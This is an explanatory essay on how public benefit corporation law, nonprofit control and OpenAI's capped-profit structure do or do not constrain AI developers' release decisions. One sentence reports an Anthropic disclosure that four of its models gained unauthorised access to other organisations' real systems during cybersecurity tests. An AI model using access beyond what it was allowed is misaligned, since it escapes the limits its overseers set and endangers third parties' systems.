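# Public benefit corporations and nonprofit-controlled companies as tools for AI safety

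## Why some AI companies avoided the ordinary corporate form

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The charter is the founding document that sets a company's purpose, share classes and voting rights. A nonprofit-controlled company is a business whose directors answer to a nonprofit, which may earn money but may not distribute profits to owners. Some developers of advanced AI adopted these existing forms because they needed investors' money and worried about what investors might later push them to do.

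OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group has run the business since October 2025, and the original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. The company is a PBC incorporated in Delaware. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its initial public offering, also describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees can elect most of the board.

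xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, started as a benefit corporation under Nevada's version of the PBC law. It gave up that status in 2024, though The News' *OpenAI announces restructuring plan to create public benefit corporation, raise capital* still grouped it with Anthropic that December.

### Money and danger

Training an advanced AI model takes a great deal of computing power, and OpenAI learned early that donations would not pay for enough of it. OpenAI (2024) put the cash donations to its original nonprofit at $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk. The nonprofit also received computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses. In 2019 OpenAI's leaders estimated that they would have to raise on the order of $10 billion, roughly forty times everything donors had given, to build artificial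 general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. When OpenAI (2019) announced its new subsidiary, it said that no existing legal structure it knew of struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission.

The $10 billion now looks small. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus.

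The companies raising these sums also warn that their product could do catastrophic harm. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, though it found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan also reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the damage from one catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover.

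Under company law, shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, so any further damage falls on other people. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* bases its case for the company's unusual structure on externalities. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but members of the general public have no contract with it and no way to charge for the risk they bear.

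All of this can come to a head in one release decision. Suppose a company has finished a model, a rival is close behind, and the safety tests have come back ambiguous. Releasing the model brings in revenue at once, and waiting may lose customers for good. In a talk at Stanford, which STVP's *Corporate structure for ethical AI* (2024) records, a speaker from Anthropic used a hypothetical "Claude 7" to make the point. If the company did not know that the model was as safe as it wanted, it would hold the model back, and PBC status would give it some protection from shareholder lawsuits. A traditional corporation, the speaker said, would run a much bigger risk. (How much bigger is a question of Delaware law, and the answer is probably less than the remark suggests.)

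Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, and they do not think profit and safety are usually opposed, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic therefore expects its trust to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy and focus on extreme events. The founders' belief has some merit, since safety research on the most capable models requires having those models. But it also lets the company justify almost any commercial push as serving the mission, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell when the company has stopped putting the mission first. Mills noted that Anthropic conceded in the prospectus that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures.

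### Who runs an ordinary company

A company's shareholders elect its board of directors. The board sets strategy and appoints the chief executive and other officers, who hire the staff and run the business from day to day. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* gives the board authority to manage the corporation's business, or to direct those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. This exception lets founders write unusual allocations of power into a charter.

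Shareholders do not run the business, as the law-school text Open Casebook stresses, so they cannot order or forbid the release of a model. They influence the company through its directors, and Anthropic pointed out that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors. Someone injured by a company's product may have a claim for the injury but cannot vote out the board that approved the product. Companies also often pay directors partly in stock, which gives them a personal interest in its price.

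Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty, to the corporation and its stockholders. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, explains that the duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation's best interests, keep their own interests out of decisions, and follow the charter. Loyalty also forbids them to break the law for profit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide and to critically review what management gives them. Courts find a breach of care only where directors were grossly negligent, and even then a charter may free them from personal liability for damages, though it cannot do so for breaches of loyalty.

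Courts apply these duties with a presumption in the directors' favour, called the business judgment rule. If most of the board has no conflicting interest in a decision, and the board makes it with due care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess it, even if it turns out badly. In the earlier example of ambiguous safety tests, the rule would equally protect a board that released the model and one that delayed it by six months. The board that delayed could easily defend its caution as good for shareholders too, because a disaster would bring lawsuits, regulators and lost customers, and no judge would ask whether the directors had the odds right.

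### eBay v. Newmark

In 2010 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, found that two directors of craigslist had gone beyond what the rule protects. Craigslist ran the most widely used classified-advertising site in the United States. It published almost every advertisement free, charging only for job postings in certain cities and apartment listings in New York, and made no great effort to maximise profit. The two directors, founder Craig Newmark and chief executive James Buckmaster, together owned most of the shares. eBay had bought 28.4% in 2004.

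In June 2007 eBay launched a competing site, as its agreement with craigslist allowed. Newmark and Buckmaster asked it to sell its stake, and it refused. On 1 January 2008, acting as directors, they took three steps against it:

- They adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", which restricted eBay from buying more shares and made its existing ones harder to sell.
- They staggered the directors' terms, so that eBay could no longer elect a director on its own.
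- They offered new shares to any holder who gave craigslist first refusal over its stock. The two men accepted, eBay declined, and its holding fell to 24.9%.

eBay sued. The defendants argued that the rights plan protected a public-service culture, which they feared eBay would abandon if it gained control after their deaths. The judge, Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster*, expressed admiration for their wish to serve communities and ruled against them. They had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken eBay's money, so they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders. He could not accept, as a justification for the plan, a policy that "specifically, clearly, and admittedly seeks not to maximize the economic value" of the corporation. He cancelled the rights plan. He also cancelled the share issue, which he reviewed more strictly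 because the two men stood on both sides of it, and he let the staggered terms stand.

The ruling's reach is limited. eBay did not ask the court to make craigslist charge for advertisements, and Chandler did not suggest that it should. Under the business judgment rule, he wrote, the court will not question rational judgments that higher wages, charitable gifts or a particular corporate culture ultimately benefit stockholders. The court applied a tougher test to the rights plan because boards can use such plans to entrench themselves, and the defendants made no serious attempt to show that their policy increased profits. Chandler also found that they had acted to punish eBay for competing, so the decision did not rest on corporate purpose alone. He observed that there would have been no one to object if the defendants had been the only stockholders affected.

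Under the ruling, the board of an AI company with outside investors may hold back a dangerous model as long as it can connect caution to the company's long-run value, which it usually can. Its legal position is much weaker if it admits that release would probably make the shareholders richer and that it is refusing for the sake of everyone else, even though this is when the public would most want it to refuse.

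### The nonprofit and its enforcer

A nonprofit has no shareholders. It can charge for services, run a surplus and own a business, but it must use its assets for the purpose in its founding documents. If that purpose is charitable, the organisation may also qualify for tax exemption. Charitable purposes legally include education and scientific research as well as relief of the poor. A nonprofit cannot sell investors a share of its own profits, but it can control a for-profit company that does, as OpenAI chose to do in 2019.

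A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors. Its beneficiaries are the public or some open-ended part of it, and courts do not generally let any citizen who thinks a charity has strayed from its purpose bring a case. That job usually falls to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate a charity or go to court to protect its assets on the public's behalf. Two attorneys general oversee OpenAI's nonprofit, because it incorporated in Delaware and works in California. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, likened the mission to a contract with both states. He added that courts in either state may look beyond an organisation's founding documents when they judge whether it has kept to them, so a company blog post or a founder's remark on a podcast can become evidence.

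Critics of OpenAI's later plans to restructure relied heavily on this form of oversight. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* invoked a legally enforceable duty to put the public's interests ahead of investors'. Frazier, however, argued that the attorneys general who enforce such duties no longer have the resources or political will to hold large companies to account, and he proposed that the federal government charter the leading AI developers instead. His doubt about resources is reasonable because an attorney general's office has many charities to watch and little expertise in testing AI models. It can also choose not to act.

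### Permit, require, compel

A legal form can permit directors to give up profit for safety, require them to, or give someone the power to make them. A form that permits it may not give anyone the power to enforce it, though companies and their critics often treat the three as the same.

Directors of an ordinary corporation have considerable freedom to be careful, up to the limit that Newmark and Buckmaster ran into, and PBC status gives them more. Anthropic described the benefit as "legal latitude" to weigh harm to outsiders when the board decides whether to deploy a system. This latitude protects a board that already wants to be careful, but it makes no difference if the directors would rather release the system.

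A requirement applies even to reluctant directors, but its strength depends on its wording. OpenAI's 2019 requirement was strong. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles rather than a legal corporate charter, always came first, even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake. The requirement for a public benefit corporation is looser. Anthropic tells investors that it must balance their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of those it affects. This does not require putting safety first, so a board that weighed all three and released a model despite safety concerns has probably complied.

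In an ordinary company, shareholders can act when directors ignore a requirement, but most of them have reason to use that power in favour of profit. Anthropic acknowledged that becoming a PBC does not change this, because the form makes directors directly accountable only to stockholders. It gave this as its reason for creating a trust that elects directors. The OpenAI Foundation holds a similar power over the board of OpenAI Group, and the attorneys general oversee the Foundation. But even a clear legal power to remove people can fail in practice. Its holders may know too little about a model to object in time, or the staff and investors on whom the company depends may refuse to go along with their decision.

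## What Delaware law asks of a public benefit corporation

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013 by adding eight sections, 361 to 368, to its General Corporation Law. As currently worded, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* applies every ordinary rule of Delaware company law to a PBC except where these sections add to or change those rules. Stockholders therefore still elect the board, and the business judgment rule still protects most of its decisions. The sections mainly change what the board should pursue and who may sue if it doesn't.

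### The named benefit

Section 362 defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation intended to produce a public benefit and "to operate in a responsible and sustainable manner". Its charter must identify at least one specific public benefit and state in its heading that the company is a PBC. The statute defines a public benefit broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on some category of people, entities, communities or interests other than the stockholders themselves. The statute's examples include artistic, religious, scientific and technological effects.

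An AI company can therefore choose how much safety to write into its purpose. It could name the reduction of catastrophic risks from AI, which fits the statute's wording about negative effects well. It could also name the advance of science or wide access to AI tools, and then a fast release would itself count as serving the public benefit. No state official judges whether the chosen benefit is worthy or whether the company's business threatens other public interests.

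### The balancing duty and the safe harbour

The central obligation, in section 365(a), is for directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's named public benefit. The statute does not rank or weight these interests, or specify what the board should do when it can serve one only by harming another. It also does not require directors to record how they balanced them.

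Under Section 365(b), however, becoming a PBC does not give directors a duty to people who have an interest in the public benefit or whom the company's conduct affects. If criminals used an AI model to shut down a town's water supply, the town might have a negligence claim against the developer, but it could not sue the directors for failing to weigh its interests when they approved the model's release.

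Under a "safe harbour" in the same subsection, directors satisfy their fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders if their balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

In the earlier example, the board has a finished model and ambiguous safety tests. If the directors read the results, question the safety team, discuss how close the rival is, and then vote to release, they have made an informed decision. They are also probably disinterested, even if they own a great deal of the company's stock, because under section 365(c) owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation. And a sensible person could approve the sale of a valuable product. The safe harbour therefore protects these directors, and it would also protect them if they had voted to hold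 the model back for a year.

A board that never looked at the test results would lose the law's protection for informed decisions, but its directors would still be unlikely to pay damages themselves. A charter can free directors from damages for anything short of disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance the required interests counts as neither if there was no conflict of interest and the charter does not say otherwise. A stockholder could still ask for a court order, perhaps one that stopped a release until the board had read the test results.

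### The statement to stockholders

At least once every two years, section 366 requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement about how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include:

- the objectives the board has set;
- the standards the board has adopted for measuring progress;
- objective factual information, based on those standards, about the company's success;
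- an assessment of whether the company has met the objectives.

The board thus sets the targets, chooses the measures and assesses the results. An AI company could report the number of safety papers its researchers published and leave out how often its models helped testers with dangerous requests. It could also train and release several generations of models between one statement and the next.

The statute does not require the company to publish the statement, report more often, or use a standard or certification from an outside body, but the company's charter or bylaws may require any of these.

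### Who can sue

Under Section 367, plaintiffs can bring a lawsuit of any kind to enforce the balancing duty only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% of the shares or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less.

These thresholds differ enormously for a large AI company. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $852 billion, a 2% stake is worth about $17 billion. Stockholders may pool their holdings, but it would take 1,700 employees with $10 million of stock each to reach 2%. In practice, only the biggest investors could bring a case, and they have the most money invested in the company's growth.

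If OpenAI listed its shares at the same valuation, plaintiffs would together need only $2 million of stock, about one part in 426,000 of the company. Two hundred people with $10,000 each could meet that requirement, as could almost any pension fund. The 2% test is easier to meet only for listed companies worth less than $100 million. Many people expect a stock market listing to increase the pressure for profit, but it would also make it far easier to sue over the balancing duty. Anthropic's stockholders would get the lower threshold too if the company completes its public offering.

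Many claims against directors are derivative, meaning that a stockholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Section 367 also keeps the usual conditions for these suits, including the rule in section 327 that the plaintiff must have held stock when the disputed conduct took place. A safety group that first bought shares after a reckless release, even $2 million of them, could not bring a derivative claim over that release.

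People who own no stock cannot sue to enforce the balancing requirement, even if the company's product has hurt them. The PBC sections also don't give the attorney general a role like the one that office has with charities. Section 367 doesn't limit these lawsuits to stockholders who care about the public benefit, so a stockholder may also sue on the grounds that the board gave too little weight to profit.

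### The model law in other states

Delaware was not the first state to write such a law. Reiser (2011) described a handful of states that had enacted "benefit corporation" statutes in the previous two years, all of which relied on outside standard-setting organisations to vet a company's claim to be doing good. Many states based their laws on a model act from B Lab, a nonprofit better known for its "B Corp" label. (The label is a private certification, and a company can hold it without being a benefit corporation under any state's law.)

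The model act sets a broader purpose than Delaware law. Penn State's *Benefit Corporations*, a teaching text, contrasts Delaware's specific benefit with the "general public benefit" that the model act requires, which is a material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole. The company must assess that impact against a third-party standard. The Illinois General Assembly adopted nearly the same definition. A company under this version of the law cannot pick one cause and ignore its other effects.

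Other states also require more disclosure than Delaware. According to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020), many require third-party evaluations, a director or officer specifically responsible for the benefit, and public annual reports. Delaware makes the evaluations and the designated director or officer optional.

These requirements would give outsiders something to read and criticise, but they might do less for AI safety than they seem to. A standard that suits a clothing company or a bakery will probably measure wages, waste and energy use, and may not cover whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A useful standard for AI developers would need its own tests and people able to run them.

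The model act also offers the public little more help in court. Section 305, which Penn State's *B Lab Statutory Model* reproduces, allows claims about the company's benefit or its directors' duties only through a "benefit enforcement proceeding" and rules out money damages against the company. The company, its directors, qualifying owners and anyone else named in its articles or bylaws can bring this proceeding. An AI developer could therefore use its articles or bylaws to let an independent safety organisation sue it. Delaware's section 367 seems to prevent this, since it bars any balancing suit by plaintiffs who do not own enough stock.

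### How Delaware loosened the form

The Delaware General Assembly's original law, *Chapter 122*, made it very hard for an existing corporation to become a PBC. Approved on 17 July 2013 and effective from 1 August, it required a corporation with stockholders to get the consent of 90% of every class of shares, including non-voting shares. Legislators lowered this threshold in 2015 through Senate Bill No. 75 and again in July 2020.

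| | 2013 | 2015 | Since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote to become a PBC | 90% of every class | Two-thirds of voting stock | Majority |
| Vote to stop being one | Two-thirds of every class | Two-thirds of voting stock | Majority |
| Failure to balance, without a conflict of interest | Charter could provide that it was not disloyalty or bad faith | Same | Not disloyalty or bad faith, unless the charter says otherwise |

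The 2015 law also dropped the rule that every PBC must include "public benefit corporation" or its initials in its name. A company may now leave them out if it tells people who acquire its shares that it is a PBC, though it need not give separate notice in a registered public offering.

In 2020, Delaware went further and repealed the special votes, so the majority rule for ordinary charter amendments applied instead, according to the synopsis of the Delaware General Assembly's *DE HB341*. Stockholders who opposed a conversion to PBC status also lost the right to make the company buy their shares at a fair price set by a court. That right could have made conversion expensive for a company with many unhappy investors.

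The act changed the default rule on liability so that a disinterested director's failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the PBC's charter says it does. Previously, a PBC needed a charter provision to get that protection. The act also added the sentence about directors' stock ownership and clarified that the 2% threshold applies to all suits, not only derivative ones.

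Making it easier to become a PBC probably helped the form spread, because founders no longer had to win over nearly every investor. But the same act also made it easier to leave. Unless its charter requires a larger vote, a company can now drop its PBC status, and with it the public purpose, if the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting stock agree. Previously, holders of 34% could block it.

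### The first ruling

For thirteen years, no court directly addressed the duties of PBC directors, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* by Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues. The first decision came on 29 July 2026, in a case about student loans.

MPower Financing is a Delaware PBC that lends international students money to study in the United States. Its agreements with its own lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, but it had failed to raise enough. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, offered help. They already held nearly $109 million of the company's debt and 25.5% of its common stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two of MPower's directors.

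One day before the deadline, the funds raised their offer from $15 million to $20 million, on the condition that they could convert the old debt into stock at $2.04 a share, a price later raised to $2.25. Investors in the last funding round, in 2021, had paid $15.50. Conversion would raise the funds' stake to nearly 85% and cut everyone else's from 74.5% to about 15%.

MPower's board appointed a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and the adviser invited competing offers. The company's outside lawyer and its chief executive recommended a stockholder vote. Two groups that together owned more than half the stock objected to the deal in writing and demanded a vote. The committee approved the transaction on 28 March 2025 without a stockholder vote. The deal also gave the funds the right to appoint seven directors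 and to veto new stock, mergers and the hiring or firing of managers.

Stockholders with nearly 30% of the shares sued the committee for breach of fiduciary duty and the funds for assisting the breach. They relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware case that requires directors selling control of an ordinary corporation to seek the best price reasonably available. Courts review whether the directors acted reasonably in seeking that price, under a standard called enhanced scrutiny, which is stricter than the business judgment rule.

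In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.*, the judge (Cook, 2026) held that the duty to get the best price does not apply to PBC directors, because it contradicts the statute's instruction to balance. He thought enhanced scrutiny might still apply in a modified form, with the court asking whether the balancing was reasonable. He did not have to decide this, since the stockholders could not overcome the safe harbour.

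The stockholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested. Cook held that to show it was uninformed, they had to allege facts about all three interests in the statute, but their complaint dealt only with the search for a better price. He treated the question of whether any sensible person could have approved the deal as one of "waste", which in Delaware means that the company got essentially nothing for what it gave. MPower, however, got the cash it urgently needed. He dismissed the case with prejudice, so the stockholders could not bring it again.

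The stockholders argued that the committee had done no balancing, but they first raised this in a brief after filing their complaint, and they based it on the absence of any record of balancing. Cook rejected the argument because it came too late and had too little support. He noted that the stockholders had not used their right under section 220 to inspect certain company records before suing. The court therefore did not examine whether the directors had in fact balanced anything. No Delaware court has yet held that a PBC's directors failed to do the required balancing.

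A stockholder who wanted to bring such a claim against an AI company would do better to inspect its records first. If the minutes showed that the board approved a model without receiving its safety test results, the stockholder could plead that fact in the complaint. Even that might not be enough. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) reads Cook as requiring facts showing that directors failed to inform themselves about any of the three interests. A board that studied its revenue forecast closely but ignored the safety tests might then count as informed. That would be strange, because a board cannot balance an interest it knows nothing about. A later court may well read the passage more narrowly if a plaintiff does complain that the board neglected the public.

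Damages would also be hard to recover. Cook observed that directors who "utterly failed to attempt to" balance might conceivably have acted in bad faith, but that section 365(c) appears to prevent courts from treating that failure as bad faith when deciding damages, unless the directors had a conflict of interest. He did not decide the point because the defendants had not relied on the subsection. He also noted that being an investor's nominee does not on its own give a director a conflict, which matters for any AI company whose investors choose some of the board.

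### Protection for the careful and the careless

Law firms that advise companies welcomed the decision. Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote that PBC directors "can and must balance" the three interests, and Simmerman and colleagues concluded that a disinterested, informed board with a rational purpose should have significant protection and flexibility. On this reading, the form does what its supporters in AI want, which is to remove the fear that stockholders will sue a board for being careful.

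The public benefit form adds little when a board delays a release, because an ordinary board can already defend most delays. It helps more when directors want to say openly that they refused a release for other people's sake, even though it would have made the stockholders richer. Such an admission hurt the directors of craigslist in court.

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status helps most in a sale. A struggling AI company might receive a cash bid of $60 billion from a buyer who plans to close its safety team and another of $50 billion from one who would keep it. An ordinary corporation's board that had decided to sell would have to take the higher bid, but after *Drakes Landing*, a PBC's board may take the lower one.

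It may also take the $60 billion, which is what critics of the form focus on. The directors still answer only to stockholders, as Anthropic acknowledged, and the public gains no vote or claim. Balancing profit and the mission can even make managers less accountable, since they can use either one as an excuse for falling short on the other.

The MPower case gives the critics some support. The company existed to help international students, but the students were not parties to the case, and the investors who sued were complaining about price. The committee won its protection without having to show that it had considered the students. This was partly because the plaintiffs drafted a weak complaint, and the rescue may well have been good for students if the lender would otherwise have run out of cash. Still, the burden of proof fell on the people challenging the board, as it will in a dispute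 about a dangerous model.

Sidley warned boards not to treat the ruling as permission to abandon careful process. Such process is perhaps the most that the statute reliably gets from a reluctant board, because directors who want the safe harbour have a reason to read the safety report before they vote. A company that wants tighter constraints has to write them into its own documents. These could require a large majority vote to drop PBC status, yearly publication of the benefit statement, or compliance with an outside standard. They could also give someone other than ordinary investors the power to choose the board.

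## OpenAI's capped-profit company, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI wrote constraints of this kind into its agreements in 2019 without using the PBC form. It set up a limited partnership under its nonprofit board, had every investor agree that the mission outranked profit, and capped what each could earn. This capped-profit company lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI Group PBC replaced it.

### From donations to investment

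Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit that would research AI for the public's benefit. Its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, described this work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In response to a lawsuit Musk later brought, OpenAI (2025) said he had thought from the start that a nonprofit was not "optimal" and had suggested an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit beside it.

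OpenAI ran into a money problem within two years. Its researchers were training a system to play the video game Dota, and the system kept improving as they gave it more computing power. The founders concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing a year. By mid-2017 all four wanted a for-profit company, and that September Musk's wealth manager incorporated one, a Delaware PBC named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

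OpenAI's founders disagreed over who would control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive, own most of the equity and, at least at first, control most of the board. Sutskever objected to a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk then proposed folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018.

This is one litigant's version of events, although it quotes emails from the time. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning to moneymaking behind his back after he had contributed $38 million. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether the founders had betrayed their donors.

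### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, after Musk left and before the new company launched. In it, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI also said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders.

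OpenAI's most unusual commitment in the Charter was to "stop competing with and start assisting" any project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. Keeping this promise would mean giving up the most valuable product in the industry just before finishing it. But OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to affect how AGI turned out, which gave it a reason to compete hard until another project got that close.

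The Charter had no legal force of its own, because announcing a fiduciary duty to humanity on a website does not give humanity the right to sue if that duty is breached. OpenAI could also replace the Charter, and in 2026 it issued new principles that omitted both the promise to stop competing and the duty to humanity, as Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* pointed out.

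### How the partnership worked

OpenAI announced the new company, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. OpenAI wanted to cover the cost of computing and to offer employees something like startup equity. Fortune (2019) reported that many of its corporate rivals belonged to companies with large cloud businesses, so they did not have to pay market rates for server time.

A limited partnership has a general partner, which runs the business, and limited partners, who contribute money or work and share in the profits. The nonprofit was OpenAI LP's general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. Unlike investors in a PBC, who elect its directors, OpenAI's investors had no vote over management (Fortune, 2025), so they could not replace a board they considered too cautious.

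OpenAI put the rule that its mission came first in a purple box at the top of the paperwork that investors and employees signed. It later turned the partnership into a limited liability company and kept the rule. The rule appears in the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which covers a company through which staff held their interests. Under that agreement, the duty to the mission and the Charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The company might never make a profit, and it could spend all its cash on research without owing its members anything.

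This duty went further than Delaware's balancing duty, which does not rank the interests a board must weigh. However, *Not For Private Gain* noted that OpenAI had created it by contract, in the company's operating agreement. The public had not signed that agreement, so if the board neglected the mission, the public had to rely on the attorneys general who oversee the nonprofit.

Employees were in a weak position to object. Under the Aestas agreement, a departing member had 60 days to sign a general release of legal claims against the company, or their units fell to zero. A researcher who resigned over a safety dispute and wanted to keep the right to sue would have lost all the equity they had earned.

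OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's board to hold stakes in the partnership at any time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay investors or employees.

In March 2019, three of the eight directors (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) were employees. The other five included the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was among the first investors. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether it counted an investment by a director's foundation as the director's own stake.

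### The cap and its arithmetic

OpenAI negotiated a cap with each limited partner in advance. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to agree lower multiples later, as the risk fell. The payoff rule in its simplest form is:

- the investor receives the smaller of two amounts: their share of the profits, or their investment multiplied by the cap;
- the nonprofit receives whatever remains of that share.

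An investor who put in $10 million under a 100-fold cap could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If their share of the profits came to $600 million, they would keep all of it. If it came to $5 billion, they would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion.

The company had to become enormous before the profit cap made any difference. In *OpenAI's original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026), the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla said he had invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, which amounts to a 5% stake. A cap of 100 times his investment would limit his return to $5 billion. He would reach that limit when the company was worth $100 billion if he kept the full 5%, or $200 billion if later investors diluted his stake to 2.5%.

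In 2019 those figures looked unrealistic for a laboratory with about 100 employees and no commercial products. The Observer wrote that the cap was "so high that it might as well not exist" (quoted in Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025, *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*). But investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in the autumn of 2024 and at $500 billion a year later, so the cap turned out to matter, at least for the earliest investors. The University of Michigan's endowment, for example, had invested $20 million, and court documents gave its stake a target value of $2 billion, according to The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI*.

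### Lower caps that rose every year

Later investors got lower multiples. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, an online post that gathered what outsiders then knew. Microsoft's terms support this. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that gave a target of $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the investment.

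The same trial showed that each investor had a target amount, and that the company had to pay every target before the nonprofit could collect the remainder. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit law who testified for Musk, put the targets' total at $275 billion under the 2023 agreement. Investors were also to be paid in a set order, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *University of Michigan’s $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion* (2026) reported that the university was ahead of Microsoft.

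The nonprofit also had a target, $6.08 billion, which was about 2.2% of the total and 100 times the $60.8 million at which the agreement valued its intellectual property. Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution was really fifteen times as important as that of the organisation that had founded the laboratory. That is a fair question about the first $275 billion, but the nonprofit was to get everything above that sum.

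However, that threshold was due to rise. Press reports in 2023 said that the caps would increase by 20% a year from 2025, and the 2026 testimony confirmed it. At that rate, a target doubles in just under four years. The table shows what would have been left for the nonprofit, beyond its own target, if every target had risen at that rate and the company had paid nothing out in the meantime. It ignores a further adjustment for inflation.

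| Total paid out | Left over at the 2023 targets | Left over after four yearly increases |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $500 billion | $225 billion | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $725 billion | $430 billion |

After four increases, the targets would have come to about $570 billion. Under a fixed cap, all growth beyond the cap goes to the nonprofit, but if the cap rises by 20% a year, most of that growth goes to investors too, unless the company grows much faster or pays them off early. OpenAI was spending its cash on computing, so it was unlikely to pay investors off early.

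OpenAI announced the 100-fold cap publicly but did not publish the caps it agreed with later investors. According to the online post, OpenAI had also never acknowledged the yearly increase. Profits above the caps were supposed to go to the nonprofit for humanity's benefit, but for most of the capped-profit company's life, outsiders could not work out how much the nonprofit might receive or when.

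### What Microsoft received besides a capped return

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, with an option to invest a second billion. The Information reported that much of the deal took the form of credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got a commercial licence to its technology. In March 2021, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. Neither company disclosed that agreement until January 2023, when Microsoft added $10 billion.

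In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found among the court filings, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to make far more from Azure than from its investment if OpenAI succeeded. The cap limited only Microsoft's return on its investment, so it did not apply to Azure revenue.

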